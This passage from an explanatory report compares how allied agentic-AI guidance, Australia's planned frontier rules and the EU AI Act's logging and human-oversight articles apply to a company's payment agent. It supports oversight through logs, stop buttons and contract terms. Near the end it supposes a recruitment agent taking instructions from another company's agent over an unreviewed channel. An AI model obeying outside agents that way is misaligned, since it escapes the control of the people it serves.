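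The Australian guidance does not cover agents in daily use. For those, the agency refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had released by 1 May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the joint guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, reassessing them as threats change, monitoring them closely and keeping people accountable. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, it also strongly advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies had critical infrastructure and defence in mind, but their guidance is still the closest of these documents to the payment agent's situation.

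Australia also plans binding rules. On 10 November its government announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which models the rules would cover.

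### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is already law, but its duties on logging and human oversight do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. It includes many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
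- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
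- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to do the same with its own logs. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The main group of these duties was due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

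Together, these articles cover most of what a person needs to control an agent. Logs kept for six months would also have covered the four months Google took to confirm its May breach. But Article 14 does not limit how long a stop can take, so a system could have a stop button that works too slowly to prevent harm.

### What the payment agent's owner still has to decide

The table compares how far the guidance and law reach.

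| | Binding | Covers the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| US practices | No | Possibly, as advice, since they may also apply to companies using highly capable agents |
| Australian testing guidance | No | No, it excludes agents in daily use |
| Allied guidance on agentic AI | No | Yes, as advice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, paying suppliers is not a high-risk use |

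None of them requires the company to restrict, record or supervise the agent, although accounting and data protection law may require some of this for other reasons. If the company used the same model and harness to rank job applicants, the EU duties would generally apply from December 2027. The distinction between uses makes sense for protecting people's rights, but it has little to do with how much damage an agent can do through its tools.

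Some design choices are outside the binding rules even for high-risk systems. The EU AI Act requires cybersecurity in general terms, but it doesn't specify where a company must run a model or which network connections it must block, and no article covers how agents should exchange messages. A recruitment agent could meet the logging and oversight duties and still take instructions from another company's agent through a channel that nobody had reviewed.

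Contracts can fill part of this gap. Participants in the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, ExecutiveGov reports. The company could require the supplier of its harness to report any incident within a day, keep traces for a year and allow a shutdown drill twice a year. The two should also agree which of them checks a new account number. Such a contract would bind only the company and its supplier. Anyone else harmed by the agent would have had no say in the terms and might never learn that the contract existed.
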